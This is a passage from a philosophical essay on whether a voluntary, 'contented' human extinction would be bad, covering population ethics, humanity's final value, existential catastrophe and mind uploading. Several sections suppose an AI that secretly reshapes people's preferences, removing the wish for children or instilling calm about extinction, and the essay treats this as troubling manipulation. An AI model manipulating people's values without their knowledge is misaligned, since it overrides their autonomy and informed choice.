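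One of McMahan's two replies, which resembles Beard and Kaczmarek's argument from miserable lives, is that if future misery is a reason against creating a child, future happiness should be a reason in favor. Roberts answers that the cases differ because the miserable child exists in the world where it loses out and the happy child doesn't, but this will persuade only someone who already accepts her rule about which losses count.

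McMahan's other reply concerns a distant planet that we could populate. Most of the people there would have good lives, and far fewer would have terrible ones. If the good lives count for nothing, only the misery counts, and we have to leave the planet empty. Roberts thinks it is permissible to populate it, because each possible person has a good chance of a good life. She compares this to a parent taking a risk that will probably make their child's life much better.

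But Roberts also says that the populated planet would be a worse outcome than the empty one, because some people there are miserable. This is hard to accept. The same reasoning seems to imply that extinction would usually be the better outcome, even when it would be permissible for humanity to continue, because any realistic human future contains some miserable people.

McMahan acknowledges that his position has its own difficulty. Extinction may matter less than he thinks if the reason to create happy people is weak, but a strong reason may give people a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept.

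It might help that weak reasons can add up. Suppose a point of welfare for someone who would otherwise never exist counts for only a fraction *w* of a point for someone who exists anyway. In the comparison above, continuing costs the first generation 0.2 trillion points and gives later generations 49.5 trillion. Continuing is better if

49.5*w* > 0.2

so *w* needs to be only about 0.4%. At 1%, a child whose life is worth 50 points gives a couple a reason worth half a point, which almost any reason of their own would outweigh. Yet the later generations together would outweigh the first generation's sacrifice by more than two to one.

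McMahan also points out a problem with such a low weight. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be worth 50, or wait a year and have a different child whose life would be worth 70. At a weight of 1%, the 20-point difference counts for only 0.2 points, and most people would think it matters more than that.

Roberts rejects such weights altogether. She asks whether bringing twenty more children into existence could make up for letting one two-year-old's welfare fall from 10 to zero. If each new child also had a welfare of 10, then at a weight of 1%, twenty wouldn't be enough but more than a hundred would. Roberts thinks no number would be enough. This is a strong objection to letting new lives make up for harm to existing people, but less clearly an objection to regretting the loss of new lives when nobody has to suffer for them.

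### The case for welcoming the ending

Benatar's case for extinction rests largely on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. So any life that contains some pain is worse than nonexistence in one respect and better in none. Benatar concludes that existence is a net harm, however happy the life.

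Mogensen finds a flaw that doesn't depend on rejecting the asymmetry. Consider three possibilities for a man whose life would have two parts:

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The mild life contains no pain, and Benatar says such a life is neither better nor worse than never existing. The mixed life contains a little pain, but it seems clearly better than the mild one, because the much greater pleasure in the first part makes up for the pain. If the mixed life is better, it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this result, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth suffering a little at one time for much greater happiness at another.

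In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) look for an argument that would convince more people. They grant that your child will probably have a decent life, but say that if your family line lasts long enough, somebody in it will be truly miserable. They argue that parents create their own version of Omelas, a town in a story by Ursula K. Le Guin where everybody's happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and darkness.

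If 1% of lives are miserable, a hundred generations of 10 billion people would include 10 billion miserable people, while a single last generation would include 100 million.

Matti Häyry, a philosopher, defends only voluntary extinction. He wants to reduce suffering but also requires respect for people's autonomy, so nobody has a duty to bring extinction about, and people who want children may have them. Amanda Sukenick, an activist, also accepts voluntary extinction but thinks this position does too little about the suffering of wild animals.

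A defender of the total view would reply that the good lives far outweigh the bad ones. If each miserable life has a welfare of −50, the total for a hundred generations falls from 50 trillion to 49 trillion. Häyry and Sukenick anticipate this reply and object to sacrificing a few people to benefit the many.

But most human misery differs from the misery in Omelas, where the child's suffering keeps everyone else happy and nobody can help the child without ruining the town. In an ordinary family line, the happy descendants don't need anybody to be miserable. Parents and governments can try to prevent misery, and everyone is better off if they succeed.

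The argument is weaker still if AI is powerful enough to produce a contented extinction. An AI that can keep 10 billion people comfortable as their society winds down could presumably prevent a lot of misery in later generations too. Häyry and Sukenick discuss the philosopher David Pearce's hope that biotechnology will eliminate suffering, and dismiss it as a relic of 1990s optimism. They may be right about biotechnology, but if AI lets the last generation live at a welfare level of 70, perhaps the next 99 could as well, and extinction would then prevent more total welfare.

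Häyry and Sukenick also argue that parents manipulate their children into seeing parenthood as the meaning of life before the children can judge for themselves. Even if that is true, it gives them little reason to welcome an AI installing the opposite preference without asking. Their argument fits much better with a case where people reflect freely, without such manipulation, and decide to stop having children.

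### How much consent changes

To see how much consent matters, suppose someone forces the last generation to stop having children, which makes them so unhappy that their welfare is only 30. The table compares this with the contented ending. Each loss is relative to humanity continuing for a hundred generations at a welfare of 50.

| Ending | Loss on the total view | Loss on a person-affecting view |
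|---|---|---|
| Forced, with welfare at 30 | 49.7 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| Contented, with welfare at 70 | 49.3 trillion | None, and a gain of 0.2 trillion |

On the total view, making the ending voluntary and pleasant reduces the loss by less than 1%. Nearly all the loss is the welfare of people who would otherwise have existed, and the last generation's consent doesn't restore any of it. On a person-affecting view, the same change removes the loss completely.

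This also affects how much it matters whether contented people are really well off. Suppose an objective-list theorist thinks that people with AI partners miss out on so much that their welfare is only 40, however happy they feel. On a person-affecting view, the ending is then a loss of 0.1 trillion points instead of a gain. On the total view, the difference matters little, because the loss only rises from 49.3 trillion to 49.6 trillion.

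Neither view gives consent any weight of its own, so if people in the engineered case and the unshaped case both have a welfare of 70, and both endings prevent the same future lives, the two outcomes are equally good on both views. Anyone who thinks the engineered outcome is worse has to say either that the AI's interference lowered people's welfare in a way they can't feel, or that something besides welfare matters.

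## Whether humanity's survival matters apart from anyone's welfare

Some philosophers think human extinction would be a loss even if it made nobody worse off, and even if the happiness of people who never exist counts for nothing. They believe humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Many people seem to value species and languages this way. For example, someone who wants the white rhino to survive probably isn't thinking about how much rhinos enjoy their lives.

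### Humanity as something to preserve

The philosopher Johann Frick defends this view in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He rejects the idea that we should keep humanity going in order to maximize the number of happy lives, and he defends the intuition that adding happy people is often neutral. His own argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. People normally have reason to preserve things that have final value.
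3. So each generation has some reason to keep humanity going.

To support the first premise, Frick points to human capacities such as language, reason, morality, art and science. One way to test the premise is to imagine an AI gradually replacing humanity with enough contented mice to keep total welfare the same. If that would be a loss, total welfare isn't all that matters. Frick also mentions the related view that Van Gogh and Kafka made the world better through their art even though their lives didn't go especially well for them.

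Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, also think humans have value of their own, and draw on an argument by the philosopher Guy Kahane. If Earth has the only life in the universe, it may hold all the value there is, and that value could end when life on Earth does. This would make us very significant, but it wouldn't show that our survival is good. As Kahane recognizes, a pessimist can agree that life on Earth makes a huge difference to the universe but think it's for the worse.

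The second premise says "normally" because of an exception that Frick credits to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. People who love a concert savor it without trying to make it last forever. The last generation might say that humanity, like a concert, has reached its natural end. But a concert is meant to be short, and humanity has no proper length. Frick groups species with persons, objects and languages, which can all last a long time if people look after them.

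The comparison with persons causes more trouble, because valuing a person includes respecting their choices. If a patient of sound mind refuses treatment, doctors who value her may have to let her die. Perhaps valuing humanity likewise means respecting its free and considered decision to stop. Someone who believes in humanity's final value could then accept extinction if people chose it without AI shaping their preferences, and still object if AI had engineered those preferences, just as doctors should ignore a refusal if somebody drugged the patient to get it. The analogy is weak because a patient decides about her own life, while humanity has no single mind. Even if everyone alive in one century voted to stop, they would be deciding about something that many earlier people also built.

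### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter when humanity dies out. If rhinos are good and it would be better for them to exist for longer, it seems it should also be better to have more of them now. But few people think the world needs as many rhinos as possible. Similarly, jazz is good, but hardly anyone regrets that there was none in the sixteenth century, so it is unclear why it would be a loss if jazz ended early.

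Frick replies that these examples count only against trying to produce as much of a valuable thing as possible. He follows Scanlon in distinguishing values we should promote from values we should protect. People who value rhinos as a species want enough of them for the species to survive, and extra rhinos add little to that. Nobody in the sixteenth century could have preserved jazz, because it didn't exist yet, but people who love jazz today have a reason to preserve it.

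This is a good answer to both examples, but it doesn't show that a shorter human history is worse. Frick may have shown only that people who let humanity die out fail to treat it as something valuable. That would be enough for his purposes, since he is asking what moral reasons people have.

Lenman thinks the wish for successors is reasonable for local and personal reasons, because people want somebody to think about them and their work after they die. In a contented extinction, people no longer want this, so his account gives them little reason to continue humanity. On his account, one could still object to how they stopped wanting it. He thinks this wish can be a central part of an ethical life, so an AI that removed it would have taken away something worth having.

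### Whether contentment can outweigh the reason to continue

Frick accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason to preserve humanity, and he doesn't say how strong that reason is. If keeping humanity going would ruin everybody's life, people could presumably stop. But being content with extinction isn't a reason of that kind. If the staff of a library wouldn't mind it burning down, their indifference wouldn't weaken their reason to put out a small fire, although a serious risk of injury would count against trying.

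The burden on people who would have to become parents does count against continuing humanity. An AI that removes the wish for children makes this burden heavier, because raising children, which many people would have enjoyed, becomes twenty years of unwanted work. The AI has therefore created one of the strongest reasons for letting humanity end.

Frick's argument is for preserving humanity, not for keeping the population large, so the burden might still fall on very few people. Even by the highest of the estimates given earlier, 40,000 people are enough for the species to persist, or about one person in 200,000 today. If that many were willing to have families, everyone else could stay happily childless, and it is hard to see how their contentment could outweigh the reason to preserve humanity when they would have to give up so little. If nobody were willing, humanity could survive only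 if some people raised children they didn't want, and the case for letting humanity die out would be much stronger. On the total view, however, there would still be a large loss while the population stayed at 40,000, because a larger humanity could have had far more welfare.

Fanciullo objects that views like Frick's create conflicts they can't plausibly resolve. Suppose every future life would be slightly worse than no life at all. If humanity's final value outweighs this misery, people should create miserable descendants for the sake of the species. If even slight misery always outweighs it, humanity's final value seems to count for very little. One could give it a moderate weight, but any particular amount is hard to justify. The conflict doesn't arise in a contented extinction if later generations would have had good lives, because both their welfare and humanity's final value favor continuing.

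### Jonas on the duty to continue

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought humanity had a duty to continue regardless of how happy people were. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that earlier ethics took the existence of people for granted, and that modern technology had made this a mistake. He proposed a new imperative that our actions be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

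Jonas contrasted it with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. A rule that allows false promises fails this test of consistency, because if everyone followed it, nobody would believe promises. Jonas saw no such contradiction in humanity coming to an end. A generation can consistently choose its own happiness even if that means later ones never exist, just as it can sacrifice itself for them. He concluded that humanity's duty to continue must have a metaphysical basis, and that it holds even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness. He therefore accepted one of the implications that make Fanciullo doubt this kind of view.

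He didn't supply the metaphysical basis. He wrote that he got "stuck" there because modern science had undermined the idea of objective values. The closest he came to an argument was that obligations can't exist without beings able to have them, so our first obligation is to make sure there are such beings. But a duty can depend on something we have no duty to bring about. People have to keep their promises, but that doesn't oblige them to make any. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, makes a similar point about justice. Hunger gives us a reason to feed people who exist, but no reason to ensure that humanity continues.

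Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, so a couple who stay childless don't violate it. The imperative fits the companion case well, because he worried about technologies whose effects add up without anyone planning the result. He wrote that their beginnings "seem mostly innocent in their smallness". A government that could see births disappearing would have a duty to respond, even if no company or customer had done anything wrong.

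Jonas had a separate objection to artificial contentment. He asked whether we should use drugs or electrodes to make people feel happy or contented without the things that normally make them so. He thought this takes away some of a person's dignity, whether or not the person agreed to it.

This objection applies to some versions of the engineered case. If the AI removes only the wish for children, people may still be content because they have good friends and interesting work. If it also adjusts their brains so that they feel calm about the end of humanity, they would feel just as calm whether that end was good or terrible. Consent doesn't solve this problem, because a man who asks for the adjustment knows where his calm came from but still can't learn from it what humanity is losing.

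The objection goes too far if it covers every such treatment. Jonas himself called it clearly beneficial to relieve mental patients of distressing symptoms, and a drug that ends an infertile woman's hopeless longing for a child seems similar. He mainly feared that treating patients would slide easily into managing society. An AI that made a whole population calm about going extinct would be close to the most extreme case of such management.

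He also valued birth for a reason that has little to do with population size. If people abolished death, he noted, they would have to abolish procreation too, leaving a world of old people who already knew one another. However much experience they gathered, nobody would ever again see the world for the first time. All five cases involve this loss, and it begins decades before the last person dies. Jonas thought newcomers protected humanity from boredom, but AI might be able to do that too. If it can, the loss matters only if a child's fresh view of the world has some value besides entertaining everyone else.

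### Whether the last people would be wrong to feel calm

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. He considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, an idea borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, but he expects people to lose interest in many things they now care about. A scientist might see little point in working on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop.

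The people in a contented extinction are satisfied even though humanity is dying out. They may have given up long-term projects for things like friendship, food and games, which seem to need posterity less. Their satisfaction then wouldn't be a mistake, although their lives might have become narrower. But someone who spent her career planning parks for people to enjoy in two hundred years would be mistaken to feel that the work was going well.

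Some philosophers think the importance of posterity is easy to overstate. Before Scheffler's book, Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, called the claim that life would be pointless without future generations greatly exaggerated. Trisel thinks we should judge our efforts by reasonable standards, which don't require lasting effects. A doctor who cures a patient in the last generation has done something worthwhile, even though both will soon be dead. This seems right about much ordinary work, but it applies less well to the cancer researcher, whose work has a purpose that only later people could fulfill.

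Scheffler also thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. If the last people say they love music but don't care that nobody will hear it again, one might doubt that they love it very much. But people can accept an ending without being indifferent to it. Many old people are calm about their own deaths and still think life is worth living. The last generation could be satisfied that stopping was the right decision and still regret what was lost, so only a complete lack of regret would suggest a mistake.

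Scheffler's view has limited force against an AI that changes what people value because, as Knutzen explains, the view starts from what people are attached to. An AI could alter those attachments until nothing people loved depended on humanity's survival, and their calm about extinction would then fit their values. Frick could still say that they had overlooked something, because he thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, whether or not anyone is attached to it.

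### Humanity's unfinished business

Knutzen suggests that extinction might also be bad because it would leave important projects unfinished. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who didn't think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but still felt it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon.

Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing something from the value of making progress toward a goal. Art may be worth continuing forever, but it has no obvious goal that anyone could reach. The goal of science is to understand nature, so it makes sense to ask how close we are to finishing. Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even if they die long before the end. In a contented extinction, the last generation might be perfectly comfortable, but it would leave its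 predecessors' projects unfinished.

Progress of this kind can matter even if it doesn't improve anyone's life. Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful to find out how common intelligent life is in the universe, regardless of how well off the discoverers were. Knutzen also compares a long future in which culture hardly develops with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. If average welfare is the same in both, the longer future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one is more meaningful. On this view, a contented extinction after two thousand years of great achievements might be better than a million years of stagnation.

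The objection that extinction would leave humanity's business unfinished would no longer apply if humanity completed all its worthwhile projects. Knutzen accepts this and presents unfinished business as only one of several reasons why extinction would be bad. The limitation could become important quite soon, because AI systems might answer the main questions of science within a few decades, and people could then say that this part of humanity's business was done. A critic might reply that the goal is for people to understand nature, which a correct theory doesn't achieve if nobody has learned it. But that goal would give the last generation a reason to study the theory, not to have children.

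An AI could also weaken the objection by making people lose interest in collective projects. Knutzen suggests that such a project may be meaningful only if enough people find it so. If nobody cares about science anymore, there may be less value in completing it. This result is uncomfortable because a novelist who stops writing after somebody secretly drugs her has still left her book unfinished. One could avoid it by counting the interest people took in the project before the AI influenced them.

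### Whether the ending would be a catastrophe

Writers on humanity's long-term future often call extinction an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves explains why the term can't simply mean human extinction. Humanity is certain to die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and it would be odd to call that a catastrophe if we had survived as long as physics allowed. The usual definitions therefore refer to lost potential.

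The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which called a risk terminal if it would annihilate its victims or permanently reduce their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". The second condition has a loophole, because an AI could change what people aspire to. If everybody came to want nothing more than a comfortable life with an AI partner, they would have the life they aspired to. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) refers instead to the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its "potential for desirable future development". This closes the loophole, as long as "desirable" means worth wanting and not just wanted.

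In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He explains that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures include extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent dystopia.

According to the EA Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, Ord's dystopias include some that most of the people living in them want. Its example, from Bostrom, is a brilliant, technologically advanced society that machines without consciousness gradually take over, until nobody is left who can feel anything. The machines might say their lives are worth living, but they would have no welfare.

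The decline in a contented extinction could be a dystopia of the kind Ord describes if the people living through it wanted lives that lacked most of what is valuable. Ord's category shows that a popular outcome can be a catastrophe, but not that this one would be. What counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory, as the EA Forum entry points out. A classical utilitarian might use the word for a world where everyone lived as well as the luckiest people in today's richest countries, if much greater happiness had been possible.

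Total happiness may not be the right measure of potential either. In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton notes that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. Yet losing the utopia would seem terrible, and losing the dystopia much less so.

One might also argue that people who freely decide to let humanity die out have used its potential, not destroyed it. A gifted pianist who chooses to become a nurse hasn't suffered a catastrophe, even though she will never give a concert. But the nurse goes on to do something else with her life, whereas extinction rules out everything humanity might have done. Savings are a closer comparison. A woman who spends all her savings on a trip around the world has used them, but it would be strange to say the same if she burned them, even if she did so just as freely.

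Whether a decision to end humanity resembles the trip or the fire depends on what it achieves. People in the unshaped case choose freely, but that doesn't settle what their choice achieves. If Benatar is right that every birth does serious harm, they have prevented an enormous amount of harm, but if he is wrong, they have thrown away something of great value.

Whether people choose extinction freely affects when humanity's potential is lost. If no AI has shaped their preferences, they can change their minds while some of them can still have children. If an AI has given them a preference they can't give up, humanity may lose its future on the day the AI alters them, perhaps eighty years before the last person dies.

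People who are unsure about the value of extinction have a reason to wait, because the next generation could still choose it but nobody could undo it. This is a strong argument against acting on a new idea about the value of human life. But it can't be decisive forever, because every generation could repeat it, and humanity would never be justified in stopping, however long people had thought about it. The argument should get weaker if people reflect for centuries without AI influence and keep reaching the same conclusion.

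### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a version of Parfit's thought experiment to test how people judge extinction. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers classed those who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

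The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to this scenario or one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and in the fourth, they told participants that humanity would have a long and wonderful future if it survived. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

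| Scenario | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Catastrophe kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Catastrophe kills people, and survival would lead to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The sterility scenario is the closest to contented extinction, because births stop and nobody dies early. In Britain it roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The American increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. These results somewhat support the idea that killing distracts people from the loss of the future. But the sterility was an involuntary disaster, and participants may have imagined billions of people grieving over it. In a contented extinction nobody minds being childless, so the results don't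 show how people would judge one.

The experiment also can't separate concern for future welfare from concern for humanity itself. The description of the wonderful future said that people would be much happier, and the matching description of extinction said that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, so participants could have been responding to either. The zebra result fits Frick's view fairly well, since few participants were probably thinking about the happiness of zebras that would never be born. But Schubert and colleagues didn't ask participants for their reasons, and they attribute the result to people feeling less strongly about the deaths of zebras than about human deaths.

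In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. When the same people rated whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, their average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint of 4. This suggests that many of them probably thought extinction bad for some reason other than the loss of future happy people, though they may simply have pictured everyone dying.

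In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 66–70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good. When asked directly about reasons, Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress is close to what worries Knutzen. People thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

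No study seems to have tested whether people judge extinction differently when everyone chooses it, or when AI has influenced the choice. Researchers could test this by describing the engineered case to one group and the unshaped case to another, with equally happy lives and a final population of zero in both. They should probably do this soon, before AI has much influence on people's answers. When Coleman and colleagues collected their data, between July 2022 and March 2024, few people had spent years with an AI companion.

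## Whether humanity has ended if people upload or leave digital descendants

In the upload case, the last biological human dies of old age while billions of digital minds carry on. Whether humanity has ended depends on whether those minds have experiences and whether a population of them counts as a continuation of humanity. Both questions are easily confused with whether an upload is the same person as the original. Suppose a woman's upload is conscious but is a new person who mistakenly believes she is the original. The woman hasn't survived as an upload, but humanity may have continued, much as it does through children, who are also new people.

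### Where brain emulation stands

Researchers trying to copy brains into software are still working on flies. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a software copy of 139,255 neurons from a real fly's brain produces these movements. The copy can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing its own connections.

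Emulating a human brain is much further off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that no method can yet record every electrical spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. It estimates that the cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

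Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation matches it by reproducing the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on a woman's diary might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

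By this standard, Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain would be a simulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This kind of imaging can't distinguish individual neurons.

### Whether an upload has experiences

Even a perfect emulation might not feel anything. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) contrasts biological and functionalist theories of consciousness. Biological theorists think that consciousness is essentially biological, so no upload could have it. Functionalists think that it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so a good enough upload would almost certainly be conscious. They disagree about whether simulating consciousness is like simulating a rainstorm,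 which makes nothing wet, or like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer.

Chalmers favors functionalism, mainly because of an argument about gradual replacement. In it, surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to signals in exactly the same way. His behavior never changes, so he still says he is conscious. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have switched it off, which seems extremely unlikely. If it faded, he might see only in black and white while sincerely admiring the colors of a sunset. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a person could be so wrong about his own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout.

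A biological theorist can accept that people would be this wrong. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) compares the process to Alzheimer's disease in a woman whose hidden electronic assistant supplies every name she forgets. Her mind shrinks, but she can't notice this because she still does everything she used to do.

Chalmers's argument is still a good reason to think that uploads could be conscious, but it applies only to copies that reproduce everything relevant in the brain. Nobody knows yet what that includes, though Zanichelli and colleagues mention hormones and glial cells among the possibilities. The argument gives no reason to think that a simulation that merely talks like the original person would be conscious. A company could sell such simulations as uploads, and customers might not be able to tell the difference.

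### Whether an upload is the same person

Chalmers is less sure that people would survive uploading. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it, and a computer runs the copy. The biological Dave still has his house and his friends, so it seems natural to regard the digital Dave as somebody new. But if the copy isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave.

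Another argument suggests instead that people could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month. It is hard to believe that any one of these operations kills him, yet after 100 months he is entirely digital. If he can survive this over several years, perhaps he can survive it in an hour, or all at once. Chalmers leans toward thinking that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain.

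Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about teletransportation, which destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31% toward the view that the person dies.

Parfit thought that identity isn't what matters in survival. If surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies and both halves worked well, he couldn't be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are two and he was one. But both would have his memories and character, and Parfit thought this kind of psychological connection was what mattered. Walker takes a related view in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, arguing that uploading loses the "token", or particular individual, but preserves the "type", roughly as a new copy preserves a novel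 after the manuscript burns.

Whether an upload is the same person as the original matters more to the people who upload than to humanity as a whole. If uploads are conscious but aren't the same people, humanity may still continue through them, but if uploading destroys the brain, everyone who chooses it dies early, probably without realizing it. This wouldn't be a contented extinction in the sense used here, because people wouldn't be dying of old age. They could avoid early death by using a copying method that leaves the brain intact and then living out their biological lives.

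### Four possible outcomes

Whether uploads continue humanity depends partly on what "humanity" means. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers any intelligent life that originated on Earth, so uploads would qualify even if they felt nothing. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, and uploads without experiences would probably fail that test. A stricter definition might exclude even conscious uploads, for example if they had edited their minds until they had almost nothing in common with us.

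| | Uploads count as successors | Uploads don't count as successors |
|---|---|---|
| **Uploads have experiences** | Terminal but not final: conscious minds continue humanity in another form | Terminal and final: conscious minds remain, but they don't continue humanity |
| **Uploads have no experiences** | Terminal but not final: intelligent successors remain, but they feel nothing | Terminal and final: only machines that feel nothing remain |

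All four outcomes are terminal because *Homo sapiens* is gone. Whether the extinction is also final is a poor guide to how bad it is. If happy uploads were too strange to count as successors, the extinction would be final, even though their world could contain an enormous amount of welfare. The extinction would not be final if the uploads counted as successors but felt nothing, and no one in that world would enjoy anything.

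### Uploads that only seem content

The worst of these outcomes, a world of uploads that report being content but feel nothing, might look like a great success. The uploads would write novels, comfort one another and rate their lives nine out of ten in surveys. Agar thinks they might even be sincere, or simulate sincerity perfectly. If someone doubted that an upload was conscious, it would go through the digital equivalent of looking inward and then insist that it was, as firmly as a person would.

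Such reports would be no evidence that uploads are conscious. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that they are, and that they would report being content either way. After hearing a report, the probability is

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

which is what you started with. Another million reports wouldn't change it.

The reports would probably still persuade people. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly digital brains who behave normally, denying their consciousness will seem like a kind of bigotry. He may well be right about what people will believe, but a son might be unable to doubt that his uploaded mother is conscious even if she felt nothing.

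If uploads feel nothing, then on a hedonist theory welfare would end with the last biological human. Other theories might allow uploads some welfare, if achieving things or getting what one wants can be good for a being without feelings. But most people who look forward to a digital future presumably expect somebody to experience it. If nobody does, the mistake becomes permanent when the last biological human dies, because everyone left is an upload convinced that it is conscious.

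### Agar's bet against uploading

Agar argues that uploading is a bad bet while there is reasonable doubt about whether uploads would feel anything. He bases the doubt on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines sitting in a room and using a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. People outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that computers don't understand anything either, because they also just follow rules for manipulating symbols.

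If Searle is right, a person who uploads and destroys their brain is dead. A person who declines stays alive whether he is right or not, and Agar expects medicine to offer very long, healthy lives before uploading becomes possible. Let *B* be the value of the rest of someone's biological life, *U* the value of life as an upload if it works, and *p* the chance that uploading is death. Uploading is the better bet only if

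(1 − *p*)*U* > *B*

Agar suggests that even someone fairly confident that computers can think might give Searle a 20% chance of being right that they can't. Life as an upload would then have to be more than 1.25 times as good as biological life for uploading to be worth the risk.

In *Searle's wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that Agar's argument would rule out far too much, because too many ordinary actions carry some chance of death for people to avoid them all. He also thinks uploading is probably less risky than Agar believes. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014), Agar conceded that a tiny risk isn't enough to rule out uploading, but argued that the actual risk is substantial because well-informed people disagree about whether computers can think. He asked whether you would bet your life on a favorite philosophical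 theory for a small sum of money. Most people wouldn't, but that may be because the prize is so small.

Much therefore depends on how good life as an upload would be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to become millions of times more intelligent than people are now. Agar replies that few of our present desires require that much intelligence, and that such a mind might stop caring about what we care about. He suspects that most parents would find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them. Levy answers that people already enhanced by biological means might value further enhancement more than we do.

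The bet looks much better to someone who is dying. If she has one month left and could live for centuries as an upload, uploading might be worthwhile even with a 90% chance of failure. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people in her position.

Uploading is a worse bet for humanity as a whole than for her, because the risks aren't independent. If Searle is right, uploading fails for everybody. With a 20% chance that he is right, universal uploading carries a 20% chance that nobody is left to experience anything. If some communities stay biological and keep having children, human experience would continue even if uploading failed, though the loss would still be terrible.

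### Consent based on a false belief

Suppose a man agrees to upload because he expects to wake up in a computer, but the procedure kills him instead. He agreed to go on living, so it would be strange to say he consented to his death. He resembles Colburn's bank manager, who opened the safe only because she wrongly thought the gun was loaded.

But a false belief doesn't always invalidate consent. A patient who knows that an operation has a 20% death rate can consent to it even if she feels certain that she will be fine. Someone can likewise consent to the risk of uploading if he knows that philosophers disagree about whether people survive it and that no test can settle the question. He can't give that consent if the company selling the procedure has assured him that survival is certain.

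It also matters whether the person would have refused if they had known the truth. A woman who agrees with Parfit might upload so that somebody will have her memories and finish her work, without caring whether that person is really her. If the upload turns out to be someone else, she wasn't mistaken about anything that mattered to her, but she would be badly mistaken if it felt nothing.

The case is harder to judge when people have grown up with uploaded grandparents and never heard anyone doubt that uploads are conscious. Perhaps nobody has lied to them. Their agreement to be uploaded might free the company from blame if it had good reason to share their belief, but they haven't accepted the risk that uploads aren't conscious, because they don't know it exists.

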